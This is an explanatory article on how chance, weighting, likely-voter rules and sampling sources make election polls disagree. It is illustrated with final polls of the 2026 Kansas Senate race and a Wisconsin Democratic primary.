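# Why election polls disagree, and what it means when one turns out to be accurate

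## How far apart should polls of the same race be by chance alone?

In an election poll, a pollster asks a sample of people how they will vote, or have already voted, and uses the answers to estimate how the whole electorate will divide. Several organisations usually poll the same important race, including newspapers, universities, commercial firms and sometimes the campaigns. Their estimates seldom match, partly because pollsters find their respondents in different ways and adjust the answers differently. Even if they all used the same methods, some disagreement would remain because each pollster talks to different people. After the vote, news organisations compare the last polls with the result and announce which pollster came closest.

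The 2026 Kansas Senate race is a good case to measure. Adam Hamilton, a Democrat, challenged the Republican senator Roger Marshall in a state that had last elected a Democratic senator in 1932. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, collected several pollsters' final surveys for Newsweek. AtlasIntel had Hamilton ahead by 7 points, the New York Times and Siena by 5, and YouGov by 1. InsiderAdvantage, which did its last Kansas interviews in mid-October, had Marshall ahead by 1.1. Hamilton won by 5.4 points, with 51.17 percent to Marshall's 45.80 and 3.03 for the Libertarian, David Graham, according to the Kansas Secretary of State's *2026 General Election Official Vote Totals* (2026). Carpenter (2026), in *Kansas officials certify November election outcomes after close-race audits tweak totals*, reported that state officials certified the result on December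 1, after a recount added two votes to Hamilton's total.

Another poll of the Kansas Senate race, by the Washington Post and the Schar School, had Hamilton ahead 52 to 43 (Political Wire, *Adam Hamilton Opens Wide Lead in Kansas*, 2026). Political Wire also reported an Emerson College poll with Hamilton ahead 49 to 45 (*Adam Hamilton Leads in Kansas Senate Race*, 2026) and a Red Box Research poll with Marshall ahead 46 to 45 (*Kansas Senate Race Remains Tight*, 2026).

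| Pollster | Interviews | Printed margin of error | Hamilton's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post/Schar School | reported October 30 | ±3.9 | +9 |
| AtlasIntel | October 28–November 1 | ±2 | +7 |
| New York Times/Siena | October 27–November 1 | ±4.4 | +5 |
| Emerson College | reported October 30 | ±3.5 | +4 |
| YouGov | October 26–29 | ±2.8 | +1 |
| Red Box Research | reported October 26 | ±3.2 | −1 |
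| InsiderAdvantage | October 13–14 | ±2.83 | −1.1 |
| Election result | November 3 | | +5.4 |

The last column gives the margin in percentage points, calculated as Hamilton's share minus Marshall's, so a minus sign means Marshall leads. The top and bottom of the column are ten points apart. It helps to know how wide a spread chance alone would produce before blaming a pollster's method for that gap.

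### How a pollster gets from interviews to a number

Pollsters first need a way to reach voters. Many in the United States start from the voter file, a state's record of who is registered and which elections each person voted in, but not whom they voted for. For a June 2026 poll of the Democratic primary in Kansas, Change Research (2026) texted cell phone numbers on that file, directed people to an online questionnaire, and surveyed 1,022 likely voters. Other pollsters call people or, like YouGov, invite members of a standing panel who have signed up to take surveys online.

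The people who answer a poll never match the electorate exactly. They may be older, for example, or more likely to have a degree. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample resembles the electorate. If people without a degree make up half the electorate but only a quarter of the sample, each of them counts double. Change Research weighted on age, gender, race and ethnicity, education and region, using targets partly from the census and partly from the voter file's record of who voted in 2022.

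Then the pollster has to decide who will vote, using a rule called a likely-voter model. Some pollsters ask people how certain they are to vote, while others use voting records. For a poll of a group of districts, Cook Political Report (2026) published a rule based on records. It counted people as likely voters if they had voted in the 2022 general election, voted in both of the last two presidential elections, registered since the 2022 election and voted for president in 2024, or registered after the 2024 election.

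The remaining step is deciding how to count undecided voters. In its last Kansas poll, *Kansas General Election 2026* (2026), YouGov asked people who had already voted whom they had chosen. It asked undecided respondents which way they leaned and counted them with that candidate. Almost nobody remained in the "not sure" row, and the published result was 50 to 49. Red Box's 46 to 45 result leaves 9 percent for Graham, anyone else and the undecided. Any of these steps can move a poll by a point or more, and pollsters make different choices at each. Chance comes in at the start, through who happens to be in the sample.

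### Chance error on a share and on a lead

Suppose a race is exactly tied and a pollster draws 800 voters at random, all of whom answer truthfully, so the results need no weighting. The pollster will still seldom find exactly 400 supporters for each candidate, for the same reason that 800 tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly 400 heads.

The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically lands from the truth. Count each respondent as 1 if they back Hamilton and 0 if they do not. If a share p of the electorate backs Hamilton, the variance of one such score is p(1 − p), and averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n. So:

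standard error of a share = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.5 and n = 800, the standard error is 0.0177, or about 1.8 points. Roughly 95 percent of such polls land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, or 3.5 points either way. Pollsters would report that 3.5 points as the margin of error. It covers only chance in sampling, and it normally applies to one candidate's share.

The size of the electorate hardly affects how far apart polls fall by chance. A pollster would learn as much from 800 random interviews in California as in Kansas, where about 1.1 million people voted for senator, even though California has many times as many voters.

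Readers mostly care about the lead, though, and luck hits the lead harder. If a sample happens to contain ten Hamilton voters too many, it will usually contain about ten Marshall voters too few, so the gap between them is off by twenty. To get the exact figure, score each respondent +1 for Hamilton, −1 for Marshall and 0 for anything else. The average score is the margin, d. The average of the squared scores is the two candidates' combined share, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. The variance of a score is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives:

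standard error of the margin = √( (p₁ + p₂ − d²) / n )

In an even two-way race, p₁ + p₂ is 1 and the lead d is 0, so with 800 respondents the standard error of the lead is √(1/800), or 3.5 points, twice that of a single share. The margin of error on the lead is therefore about 7 points. This is twice the ±3.5 published with the poll, and it is the figure a reader needs to judge who is ahead. A poll of 800 that shows a candidate 5 points ahead is compatible with anything from a 2-point deficit to a 12-point lead. Undecided and minor-party voters reduce the margin slightly because they count as zero in the lead. If the candidates are at 46 and 45 percent, with 9 percent elsewhere, it falls from 6.9 to 6.6 points.

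Larger samples reduce chance error slowly, because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. A pollster needs about 3,100 random interviews, instead of 800, to know the lead to within 3.5 points, and more than 38,000 to know it to within one point.

### Two polls, then ten

If two pollsters carry out this ideal poll in the same week, each with its own 800 people, each lead has a standard error of 3.54 points. Because the two estimates are independent, the variance of the difference between them is the sum of their variances, 3.54² + 3.54² ≈ 25. The standard error of the difference is therefore √25, or 5 points.

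So two flawless polls of the same race will disagree about the lead by 4 points on average. They will be more than 5 points apart about one time in three, and more than 10 about one time in twenty. Chance alone is enough to explain a five-point gap between two polls, the sort that starts arguments about which firm is biased.

The gap between the highest and lowest poll tends to grow with the number of polls. For ten independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected gap is 3.08 standard errors. The standard error of the lead in a poll of 800 people is 3.54 points, so ten such polls would span about 11 points on average. In a tied race, a typical set of ten polls taken in the same week would range from one candidate ahead by about 5 points to the other ahead by about 5, even if no pollster made a mistake. Four such polls would span about 7 points on average, and twenty would span about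 13.

These are averages, so any particular set of polls can be more or less spread out. They also depend on the polls being independent. If pollsters let each other's numbers influence what they publish, the spread will be smaller than chance alone would produce.

### What weighting costs

Real polls need weights, and weights make chance error larger. Suppose a pollster interviews 600 people with degrees and 200 without, in an electorate split evenly between the two groups. Each graduate must count as two thirds of a person and each non-graduate as two. The 200 non-graduates then make up half of the estimate instead of a quarter, so if they happen to be unrepresentative of non-graduates, weighting doubles the error they add.

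The design effect expresses this as a single number, the factor by which the variance grows compared with a simple random sample of the same size. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave the usual approximation, where w is each respondent's weight:

design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

In the example, the squared weights add up to 600 × 4/9 + 200 × 4, or about 1,067, and the plain weights add up to 800. The design effect is then 800 × 1,067 / 640,000, or 1.33. The effective sample size is the number of interviews divided by the design effect, so the 800 interviews give the precision of 800 / 1.33, or 600. Kish's approximation treats the weights as unrelated to the vote. When a pollster weights on something that closely predicts the vote, part of the chance error cancels out, so the approximation can understate the poll's precision.

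A design effect of 1.5 is common for an election poll. It reduces the effective sample size of 800 interviews to 533 and multiplies every standard error by √1.5, about 1.22. The margin of error rises from 3.5 to 4.2 points on a share and from 6.9 to 8.5 on the lead. The standard error of the difference between the leads in two such polls rises from 5 points to 6.1, and the leads in ten such polls would span about 13 points instead of 11.

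Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, found that many pollsters use weights to compute their estimate but ignore them when they compute the margin of error. For some leading polls, they wrote, a correct calculation would raise the standard error by 30 percent, which corresponds to a design effect of 1.7. They named YouGov as an exception. Some polls publish their design effect. UMass Lowell's *Survey of Maine Likely Voters* (2026), for which YouGov did the interviews, reports a design effect of 1.29 on 650 respondents, which gives an effective sample of about 500.

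The Kansas polls in Stevenson's article can be used to check which pollsters accounted for survey design in their margins of error. For a simple random sample of n people and an even race, the margin of error in points is 98 / √n. If a pollster reports a larger margin, the difference is an allowance for the design.

| Pollster | Likely voters | Simple formula | Printed | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
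| AtlasIntel | 2,038 | ±2.2 | ±2 | none |
| New York Times/Siena | 736 | ±3.6 | ±4.4 | 1.5 |
| YouGov | 2,092 | ±2.1 | ±2.8 | 1.7 |
| InsiderAdvantage | 1,200 | ±2.83 | ±2.83 | none |

The printed margins of error therefore do not measure the same thing. InsiderAdvantage, with 1,200 interviews, printed the same margin as YouGov, with 2,092, most likely because YouGov allowed for its weighting and InsiderAdvantage did not. AtlasIntel's ±2, the smallest of the four, comes from the basic formula, with no such allowance, rounded down. A reader who ranks polls by their printed margins will, to some extent, favor pollsters who left out the effect of weighting.

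### Is the Kansas gap larger than chance?

YouGov and AtlasIntel each polled more than 2,000 likely voters and finished within three days of each other, but their margins differed by 6 points. AtlasIntel had the race at 52 to 45, according to Political Wire's *Adam Hamilton Ahead in Kansas Senate Race* (2026), and YouGov had it at 50 to 49.

If both polls were simple random samples, each lead would have a standard error of 2.2 points, and the difference between the two leads would have one of 3.1 points. A 6-point gap would then be 1.95 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 5 times in 100, which is about the usual threshold for statistical significance.

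But neither poll was a simple random sample. YouGov's margin of error implies a design effect of 1.7, which raises the standard error of its lead to 2.8 points. AtlasIntel didn't report an allowance for its design, so we have to guess. If its design effect was 1.5, like that of the Times/Siena poll, the standard error of its lead is 2.7 points. The standard error of the difference then rises to 3.9 points, and chance would produce a gap of 6 or more about one time in eight. Rounding adds a little more uncertainty, since leads computed from whole-number shares can be off by up to a point.

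These two polls attract attention because they are so far apart, but seven polls make 21 pairs, and at least one pair will usually look striking on its own. A fairer test compares the spread of all seven polls with the spread expected by chance. Based on the printed margins of error, the leads in the seven Kansas polls had an average standard error of a little over 3 points. Leads from seven polls of that precision should span about 9 points, and these spanned 10. At least two of the printed margins leave out the error added by weighting, so 9 is, if anything, too low. The seven polls also cover more than two weeks, in which some voters may have changed their minds.

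InsiderAdvantage polled 1,200 Kansas voters on October 9–10 and found Hamilton ahead of Marshall 48 to 47, then polled another 1,200 on October 13–14 and found Marshall ahead 48 to 47, as Skinner (2026) reported in *Adam Hamilton beats Roger Marshall, ending Kansas Democrats' drought*. The margin moved by 2 points, but the standard error of the difference between the margins in two polls of that size is 4 points. Even if no voters had changed their minds, two polls conducted the same way would show margins at least 2 points apart about 60 percent of the time.

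This doesn't show that the firms' methods played no part, because a single pair of polls is a weak test for differences between firms. Suppose YouGov's and AtlasIntel's methods led to results 4 points apart on average, which would be a very large difference. With a standard error of 3.9 points on the gap, a single pair of polls would show a statistically significant difference at the 5 percent level only about one time in six. Finding out whether two pollsters differ systematically requires comparing them over many races.

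The arithmetic so far also assumes that the people who respond are a random sample of the people who vote, which they are not. Talking Points Memo's *Poll-mageddon* (2026) recounts that the Washington Post doubted its Kansas poll even as it published it, in part because Republicans had been less willing than Democrats to take part. Sampling error is only the minimum, and the total error is usually well above it. Across 4,221 late polls of state races from 1998 to 2014, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found a typical error about twice what the published margins of error implied. Simply doubling the published margin would still be a mistake. One of the study's co-authors, Andrew Gelman, agreed with a reader who made this point in a comment on *Survey Statistics*, a January 2026 post on his blog. The reader reasoned that errors other than chance do not generally shrink as the sample grows, so they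 cannot be a fixed multiple of the margin of error, which does shrink.

### Scoring a poll once the votes are in

The most common measure of a poll's accuracy is its error on the margin. The signed error is the poll's margin minus the actual margin. YouGov's was 1 − 5.4, or −4.4, so it understated Hamilton's lead by 4.4 points. AtlasIntel's was +1.6. The absolute error drops the sign, so it was 4.4 points for YouGov and 1.6 for AtlasIntel.

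The mean signed error shows whether polls lean toward one side, while the mean absolute error shows the typical size of a miss. Across the seven Kansas polls, the mean signed error is −2.0, because the two polls that overstated Hamilton partly cancel the five that understated him. The mean absolute error is 3.5. A pollster who was 6 points too Democratic in one state and 6 points too Republican in the next would have a mean signed error of zero, so Stevenson ranked pollsters by mean absolute error over six Senate races, including Kansas.

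A poll's error is hard to judge without knowing how far an unbiased poll would miss by chance. The average miss of an unbiased poll is about 0.8 standard errors, so a random poll of 800 people would miss the margin between the candidates by 2.8 points on average. The Times/Siena poll in Kansas had an effective sample of about 500, and an unbiased poll of that size would miss by 3.6 points on average. The Kansas poll missed by 0.4 points, and an unbiased poll of its size would come that close about one time in fifteen.

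It is also easy to compare a miss with the wrong margin of error. YouGov's 4.4-point miss on the lead in Kansas was within its margin of error on the lead, which was about 5.6 points. Stevenson's article makes the miss look like a clear failure by comparing it with YouGov's "2.8-point sampling error", which applies to a single candidate's share. InsiderAdvantage missed the lead by 6.5 points, outside its margin of about 5.7, though its poll was almost three weeks old by election day. Academic studies may measure error on a different scale. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues use one party's share of the two-party vote, which leaves out everyone else, and an error of 3.5 points on that scale is an error of 7 points on the lead.

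Another way to measure a poll's error is to average the distance between each candidate's share in the poll and in the result. This average is higher when a poll leaves many voters undecided, whereas the margin can be right even if both candidates' shares are far too low.

Another is whether the poll had the winner ahead. This is the easiest to explain and the least informative. By this standard, YouGov's +1 in Kansas counts the same as AtlasIntel's +7. The result also depends heavily on how close the race was. A perfect poll of 800 people will show the eventual winner behind nearly 30 percent of the time if the winning margin is 2 points, but about 6 percent of the time if it is 5.4, as Hamilton's was. Pollsters who work in lopsided states will therefore have excellent records by this standard.

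Elizabeth Martin, Michael Traugott and Courtney Kennedy proposed an index in 2005, in *A Review and Proposal for a New Measure of Poll Accuracy*, that avoids some of these problems. They take the ratio of Republican to Democratic support in the poll, divide it by the same ratio in the result, and take the natural logarithm:

A = ln[ (poll Republican / poll Democrat) / (actual Republican / actual Democrat) ]

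Zero is a perfect score. A positive score means the poll was too favourable to the Republican, and a negative score means it was too favourable to the Democrat. Because the index uses only the ratio between the two main candidates, it can score a poll with 10 percent undecided on the same scale as a poll with none. In a close race, one point of error on the margin changes the score by roughly 0.02. YouGov's Kansas poll scores ln[(49/50) / (45.80/51.17)] = +0.09, and AtlasIntel's scores −0.03.

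Which poll was "most accurate" can depend on how accuracy is measured. Suppose the Democrat wins a race 50 to 48, and there were two final polls. Poll A had the Republican ahead 50 to 49. Poll B had the Democrat ahead 45 to 42, with 13 percent undecided or choosing someone else.

| Measure | Poll A (D 49, R 50) | Poll B (D 45, R 42) | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed error on the margin | −3 | +1 | B |
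| Absolute error on the margin | 3 | 1 | B |
| Average error on the two shares | 1.5 | 5.5 | A |
| Named the winner | no | yes | B |
| Martin, Traugott and Kennedy's A | +0.06 | −0.03 | B |

Pollster B can advertise that it called the race and came within a point of the margin. Pollster A can answer that it was within 2 points on both candidates, while B was 5 points off on one and 6 on the other. Both claims would be true. How much A's complaint matters depends on what a poll is for. If a poll is supposed to describe opinion on the day of the interview, leaving undecided respondents as undecided is honest. If it is supposed to forecast the vote, B's forecast was incomplete, and it got the margin right because the undecided respondents happened to split almost evenly.

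Something close to this happened in Kansas. Emerson's 49 to 45 missed the margin by 1.4 points and AtlasIntel's 52 to 45 missed it by 1.6, so Emerson was closer on the margin, as it also is on Martin, Traugott and Kennedy's index. But the 0.2-point difference between their errors is smaller than the rounding in the published shares. AtlasIntel was much closer on the shares, within a point on both candidates, while Emerson had Hamilton more than 2 points too low.

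## How can pollsters with similar interviews publish different results?

In 2016 the New York Times removed chance from the comparison by having different pollsters analyze the same interviews. Nate Cohn, who runs the paper's polls with Siena College, sent the raw data from 867 interviews in one Florida poll to four outside teams. Each team estimated Hillary Clinton's lead over Donald Trump as it would for its own poll. Cohn published their estimates in The Upshot, the paper's data section, alongside the one from the Times and Siena. Gelman's *Trump +1 in Florida* lists all five.

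| Who analysed the 867 interviews | Clinton's margin |
|---|---|
| Margie Omero, Robert Green and Adam Rosenblatt | +4 |
| Charles Franklin | +3 |
| Patrick Ruffini | +1 |
| New York Times/Siena | +1 |
| Sam Corbett-Davies, Andrew Gelman and David Rothschild | −1 |

The teams used the same respondents' answers, but their margins spanned 5 points. Cohn attributed the gap to pollsters' decisions about who is a likely voter and how to match respondents to the electorate's demographics. Gelman's team differed from the others mainly because it adjusted for party registration. It did this with multilevel regression and poststratification, in which a statistical model estimates how each type of voter will vote and the analyst averages those estimates in proportion to each type's share of the electorate. The sample contained more registered Democrats than the team expected from Florida's 2012 voters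 and the likely changes since then, so the adjustment moved the margin towards Trump. This brought the team closest to the result, a 1.2-point Trump win in Florida, but one race is little evidence that a method is better.

Gelman thought the range looked bigger than it was. The five margins have a standard deviation of about 2 points, while the lead in a poll of 867 people has a standard error of 3.4 points from chance alone. Combined, they give √(3.4² + 2²), or about 3.9 points. In any single poll, then, chance matters more than the analyst's choices. But each new sample has its own chance error, while a pollster usually makes the same choices in the next poll. The experiment also held constant everything before the analysis, including where the respondents came from.

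### Where respondents come from and how pollsters reach them

The Times/Siena poll draws its samples from voter files. CNN uses a random panel, whose members the pollster recruits by chance and interviews repeatedly. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, whose members volunteer. These examples come from *Polling is becoming more of an art than a science*, for which Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's forecasting site, interviewed pollsters after the 2024 election.

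A random panel can fall well short of the ideal sample in the last section because many of the people invited to join never answer its surveys. *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, reports that 92 percent of the 5,602 members of Pew's random panel invited to an August 2026 survey answered it. But the response rate was 3 percent after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had dropped out. Voter-file polls also have trouble with people who don't respond. An opt-in panel never gives most voters a chance of selection, so its pollster relies more on later adjustments.

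None of these sources has a fixed lean. Pasek, Mercer and colleagues reviewed the 2024 polls for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, in *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls*. They found that voter-file polls occasionally did slightly worse than polls from opt-in panels or random addresses, and that the choice between phone, text and web interviews was only weakly related to error.

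In a particular race, though, the way a pollster reaches people can heavily favour one candidate. In the August 2026 Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, Francesca Hong, a socialist, faced David Crowley, the centre-left executive of Milwaukee County. State Navigate, a nonprofit that polls on state politics, texted people on the voter file a link to an online questionnaire. In its *Wisconsin 2026 Democratic Primaries* (2026), Hong led Crowley 54 to 18 among respondents whose phones had an out-of-state area code, but only 35 to 31 among those with Milwaukee's 414 code. A pollster who dialled random Wisconsin numbers would have missed people who had moved there and kept their old numbers, and found a smaller lead for Hong.

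Opt-in panels also include bogus respondents. In *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, Dimock (2026) describes bot farms that use AI and people who fill in surveys to make money. He writes that such respondents are becoming harder to remove and that they particularly distort estimates for Hispanic adults and young people. If bogus respondents choose answers at random, they shrink the leader's margin. For example, if they make up 5 percent of a sample, a 10-point lead becomes 9.5. If they pose as members of an underrepresented group, the weights count each of them more than once.

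Mercer (2026), another Pew researcher, found in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data, but no single method does so reliably. According to a local news report, *Pew finds no simple way to remove bogus respondents from online polls* (2026), Pew used a November 2024 survey of 11,114 adults to test attention-check questions, an automated screening service, and matching respondents to the voter file.

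Some firms now have an AI model produce survey answers instof interviewing people. Pew tested "digital twins", AI stand-ins for real people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reported that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and made more errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) added that they exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Either fault could distort an election margin, because Republicans and Black voters each strongly favor one party.

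### Which traits pollsters weight

Nearly every pollster weights on age, race and gender, so those choices explain little of the difference between firms. Whether a firm weights on education explains more. In *Pollsters are weighting surveys differently in 2024* (Good Authority, 2024), Brian Schaffner and Caroline Soler of Tufts University compared national polls published after Kamala Harris entered the 2024 race, allowing for interview method, date and whether the poll covered likely voters, registered voters or all adults. Harris's margin over Trump was almost 2 points lower in polls that weighted on education than in those that did not. Weighting on whether people lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside lowered it by more than 1 point.

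Both adjustments work for the same reason. Graduates answer polls more readily than other people and have recently voted more Democratic, so an unadjusted sample is too Democratic. Just over half of national polls weighted on education in the last weeks of the 2016 campaign, and 83 percent did in 2024. Schaffner and Soler's figures are averages across firms. Firms that weight on education may differ in other ways, so education weighting may not account for the whole 2 points.

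Party affiliation should be a better trait to weight on because it predicts the vote so well, but there is no official national count of Democrats and Republicans. Pollsters take their targets from other surveys, which disagree. Gallup found Democrats 3 points ahead in party affiliation in August 2024 and Republicans 5 points ahead in September. If 95 percent of each party's supporters back its candidate, switching between those targets moves a poll's margin by about 7 points.

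The definition of a party supporter matters as well. G. Elliott Morris (2026), in *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party*, compared two estimates of how many independents lean towards a party. Morris is a data journalist who publishes polls with the firm Verasight. Verasight's July estimates had 13 percent of adults leaning Democratic, 10 percent leaning Republican and 16 percent leaning neither way, while Pew Research Center's had 19, 15 and 10 percent. Pew gets its benchmarks from its *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS)*, an annual survey that people can answer on paper, online or by phone.

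Morris then recalculated his own polls from May to July 2026, which asked people which party they would support for Congress. The published average had Democrats ahead by 7.1 points, with a three-year average of Pew's party figures as the target. Using only the 2026 figures raised the lead to 7.9, because Republicans had been a larger share of adults in the two earlier years. Counting leaners as members of their party raised it to 8.7, and setting separate targets for party members, leaners and pure independents raised it to 9.2. Morris regards all four methods as defensible, but their results differ by about 2 points on the same interviews.

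### One Wisconsin poll with several sets of weights

Weighting can matter much more in a primary, where all the candidates belong to one party and pollsters have few benchmarks that predict the vote. In Wisconsin's August 11 primary, Crowley beat Hong by 39.8 to 39.3 percent. State Navigate's last poll, which finished interviewing five days earlier, had Hong about 20 points ahead. Morris (2026), who wrote the weighting program that State Navigate uses, got the raw data and weighted it again in *I re-analyzed the raw data from Wisconsin's primary polls*, published two days after the vote.

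A week earlier, polls in Michigan had overstated another left-wing candidate, Abdul El-Sayed, by 12 points. In response, State Navigate halved its target for voters under 30, from 18 percent of the electorate to 9, and raised its target for those 65 and over from 34 percent to 44. It also published two tests of its result under more extreme assumptions, which the table shows beside Morris's weights.

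| Weights on the August interviews | Hong's lead over Crowley |
|---|---|
| None (decided voters only) | +23.8 |
| State Navigate's own targets | +20.7 |
| State Navigate's test: 51 percent aged 65 or over, 7 percent under 30 | +17 |
| State Navigate's test: 90 percent moderates and conservatives | +15 |
| Morris: party, age, race, sex and education, from the voter file | +13.8 |
| Morris: the same, plus ideology and income | +2.4 |
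| Result | −0.5 |

State Navigate's own weights changed little because its sample already matched its targets. Morris set new targets from the records of people who had voted in past primaries, more than half of whom were 65 or over. This cut the error on the margin from about 24 points to about 14, according to his August article, or to about 10, according to a later one.

The remaining error came largely from ideology. Even with the new targets, 38 percent of the weighted sample called themselves very liberal, compared with 25 percent in an exit poll of the 2016 primary. Weighting the sample to match the 2016 figure moved the margin by about 11 points, and also weighting on income reduced the error to about 3 points. Pollsters don't normally weight on ideology because nobody knows how many liberals there are in the electorate. In *Advanced Topics in Weighting*, Trussler uses this example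 to explain non-ignorable nonresponse, his term for the nonresponse bias that weighting cannot fix.

Pollsters at Marquette University, whose last poll had Hong 31 points ahead of Crowley, objected to Morris's age targets. Wisconsin does not release voters' ages, so the company that sells the voter file fills them in from commercial sources. According to Marquette University Law School's *Wisconsin’s L2 Voter File Vastly Understates the Number of Young Registrants* (2026), the file has birth dates for 94 percent of registered voters aged 65 and over but only 3 percent of those under 25. Morris had left out people of unknown age and concluded that voters under 30 made up 2 or 3 percent of the primary electorate.

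The objection is good and weakens part of the reanalysis. Morris had already tested larger shares of young voters. When he assumed that most people of unknown age were under 30, Hong's lead rose from 13.8 points to 19.7 without the ideology and income targets, and from 2.4 to 8.4 with them. In his reply, *What percent of Wisconsin likely Democratic primary voters are ages 18-30?* (2026), Morris settled on 9 percent. But State Navigate had already used 9 percent for its August poll, so that poll can't have missed mainly because it included too many voters under 30. Other differences, such as Morris's use of party and his larger share of older voters, would have to explain the miss.

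Ideology made the biggest difference, but Morris chose that target after the result was known. Before the vote, a pollster had no way to tell whether 25 percent or 38 percent was right. Morris advises pollsters to publish results for several assumptions, which in this case would have ranged from a tie to a 20-point lead.

Part of the gap also came from a real change in opinion. Axios' *Pollsters missed again in Wisconsin* (2026) attributed the miss to fast movement in the race's last week. State Navigate had interviewed some people in both July and August, and among the 633 whom Morris could match, Hong's lead over Crowley fell from 33.6 points to 27.1 in about ten days. Weighting could not have accounted for decisions voters made after the interviews ended.

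### Weighting on the last vote

In a general election, pollsters can ask respondents how they voted last time and weight the answers to match the actual result, a benchmark that primaries lack. In the last weeks of the 2016 campaign, one in four national polls weighted on either past vote or party affiliation. By 2024, almost 70 percent weighted on at least one of the two, according to *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote* (Keeter and Kennedy, 2026). Pew Research Center has weighted on party affiliation since 2014 and later added past presidential vote, as it explained in *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote*.

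To see what past-vote weighting does, suppose the Republican won the last election 51 to 49 and the same people are about to vote again. Among past Democratic voters, 95 percent will vote Democratic again and 5 percent will switch, so the Democrat leads by 90 points. Among past Republican voters, 90 percent will stay and 10 percent will switch, so the Democrat trails by 80. The Democrat's true lead is therefore 0.49 × 90 − 0.51 × 80, or 3.3 points. Two pollsters each interview 1,000 people, and by luck or nonresponse one gets too many past Democratic voters and the other too few.

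| | Poll A | Poll B |
|---|---|---|
| Voted Democratic last time | 54% | 47% |
| Voted Republican last time | 46% | 53% |
| Democrat's lead, unweighted | +11.8 | −0.1 |
| Democrat's lead, weighted to 49–51 | +3.3 | +3.3 |

The polls start 12 points apart, and weighting makes them identical. Real polls would still differ a little, because the share of people who switch also varies from sample to sample. But most of the chance error in a lead comes from how many past supporters of each party the pollster happens to reach, and the weights remove that error. For a random sample of 1,000, this reduces the standard error of the lead from 3.2 points to 1.7.

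The adjustment lowered Poll A and raised Poll B. Opposite shifts like these help explain why Schaffner and Soler found that polls that weighted on past vote in 2024 were, on average, only 0.2 points better for Harris than polls that did not. A method can change individual polls a lot while barely changing their average.

The 49–51 target can be wrong. Suppose some of last time's Republicans stay at home, so that past Democrats make up 51 percent of the people who vote. The Democrat then wins by 0.51 × 90 − 0.49 × 80, or 6.7 points. Both polls still show a lead of 3.3, so both understate it by 3.4 points. Each point of error in the target shifts the lead by 1.7 points. People who did not vote last time cause a similar problem, because the old result contains no information about them. Pasek and colleagues found that many people who voted in 2024 but not in 2020 leaned Republican, and that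 polls underestimated their share of the electorate.

Past-vote weighting also depends on people correctly remembering how they voted. Suppose a sample has the right mix of past voters, but 2 in every 100 respondents voted for the losing Democrat last time and now say they voted for the Republican. The pollster sees 47 percent past Democrats and 53 percent past Republicans, and gives the Democrats more weight even though the sample was already balanced. If the two who misremembered still vote like other Democrats, the Democratic lead comes out at 6.6 points instead of 3.3. So when people wrongly remember backing the winner, past-vote weighting favours the party that lost. Schaffner and Soler note that some pollsters have found people's reports of their past vote to be highly accurate, and the size of this error probably varies from one election to the next.

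Cohn does not weight the Times/Siena poll on recalled vote. He told Silver Bulletin that doing so would have made polls less accurate in every presidential election since 2004, though it seems to have helped in most states in 2024. As a compromise, he suggested that pollsters weight a new sample to the past vote reported in their previous three polls. That would guard against a freak sample like Poll A without assuming that the last electorate will turn out again.

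AAPOR's task force tested all these adjustments on real data. Twenty-four polling organisations gave it individual answers from their 2024 polls, and Pasek and colleagues weighted 59 of the samples in several ways. The table gives the average signed error on the margin between the two main parties, with the standard deviation across samples in brackets. A positive number means the polls were too Democratic on average. Each column leaves out either the three samples that came without the firm's weights or the eleven that had no question on 2020 vote.

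| Weights | Leaving out samples with no firm weights | Leaving out samples with no 2020 vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 (7.6) | +9.9 (7.5) |
| Demographic | +5.5 (4.0) | +5.1 (5.2) |
| The firm's own | – | +4.3 (4.8) |
| The firm's own, then demographic | – | +3.5 (4.0) |
| Demographic and 2020 vote | +3.4 (4.1) | – |

The people who answered these polls favoured the Democrats by 9 or 10 points more than voters did. Common demographic weights removed between a third and a half of that error. Weighting by 2020 vote as well removed about 2 more points, which made the samples roughly as accurate as they were with the firms' own weights plus the common demographic ones. No set of weights got the average error below 3 points.

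Demographic weights cut the spread from 7.6 points to 4.0, but adding 2020 vote did not reduce it further, although the example above suggests it should. One likely reason is that the samples came from many national and single-state contests, and voters had not moved equally far from 2020 in all of them. Past-vote weighting makes polls of the same race agree, but it doesn't remove differences in swing between races. The samples are also only those that firms were willing to share.

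### Who counts as a voter

A likely-voter model favours whichever party has the more reliable supporters, which in midterm elections is usually the party out of power. *How Our Polling Averages Work*, the method statement of the poll aggregator plusminus4, notes that the president's party tends to do worse in polls of likely voters during midterms. In 2026, with a Republican president, a strict likely-voter screen would therefore usually have moved a poll towards the Democrats. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, found that polls still generally understated the Democrats' advantage.

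State Navigate's Wisconsin poll shows how much a result can depend on which respondents the pollster counts. Hong led by 8 points among people who had voted in all of the last four primaries. Her lead was 15 points among those who had voted in three, 32 among those who had voted in one or two, and 50 among those who had voted in none. State Navigate found a lead of about 20 points, but a pollster who counted only the most regular voters would have published a single-digit lead from the same interviews.

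Relying on what people say about themselves has the opposite effect. Dimock points out that respondents tend to report their aspirations, so a poll that takes them at their word includes many people who won't vote. That would have helped Hong in Wisconsin. Some pollsters weight each respondent by their probability of voting instead of simply including or excluding them, so someone with a 60 percent chance counts as six tenths of a voter.

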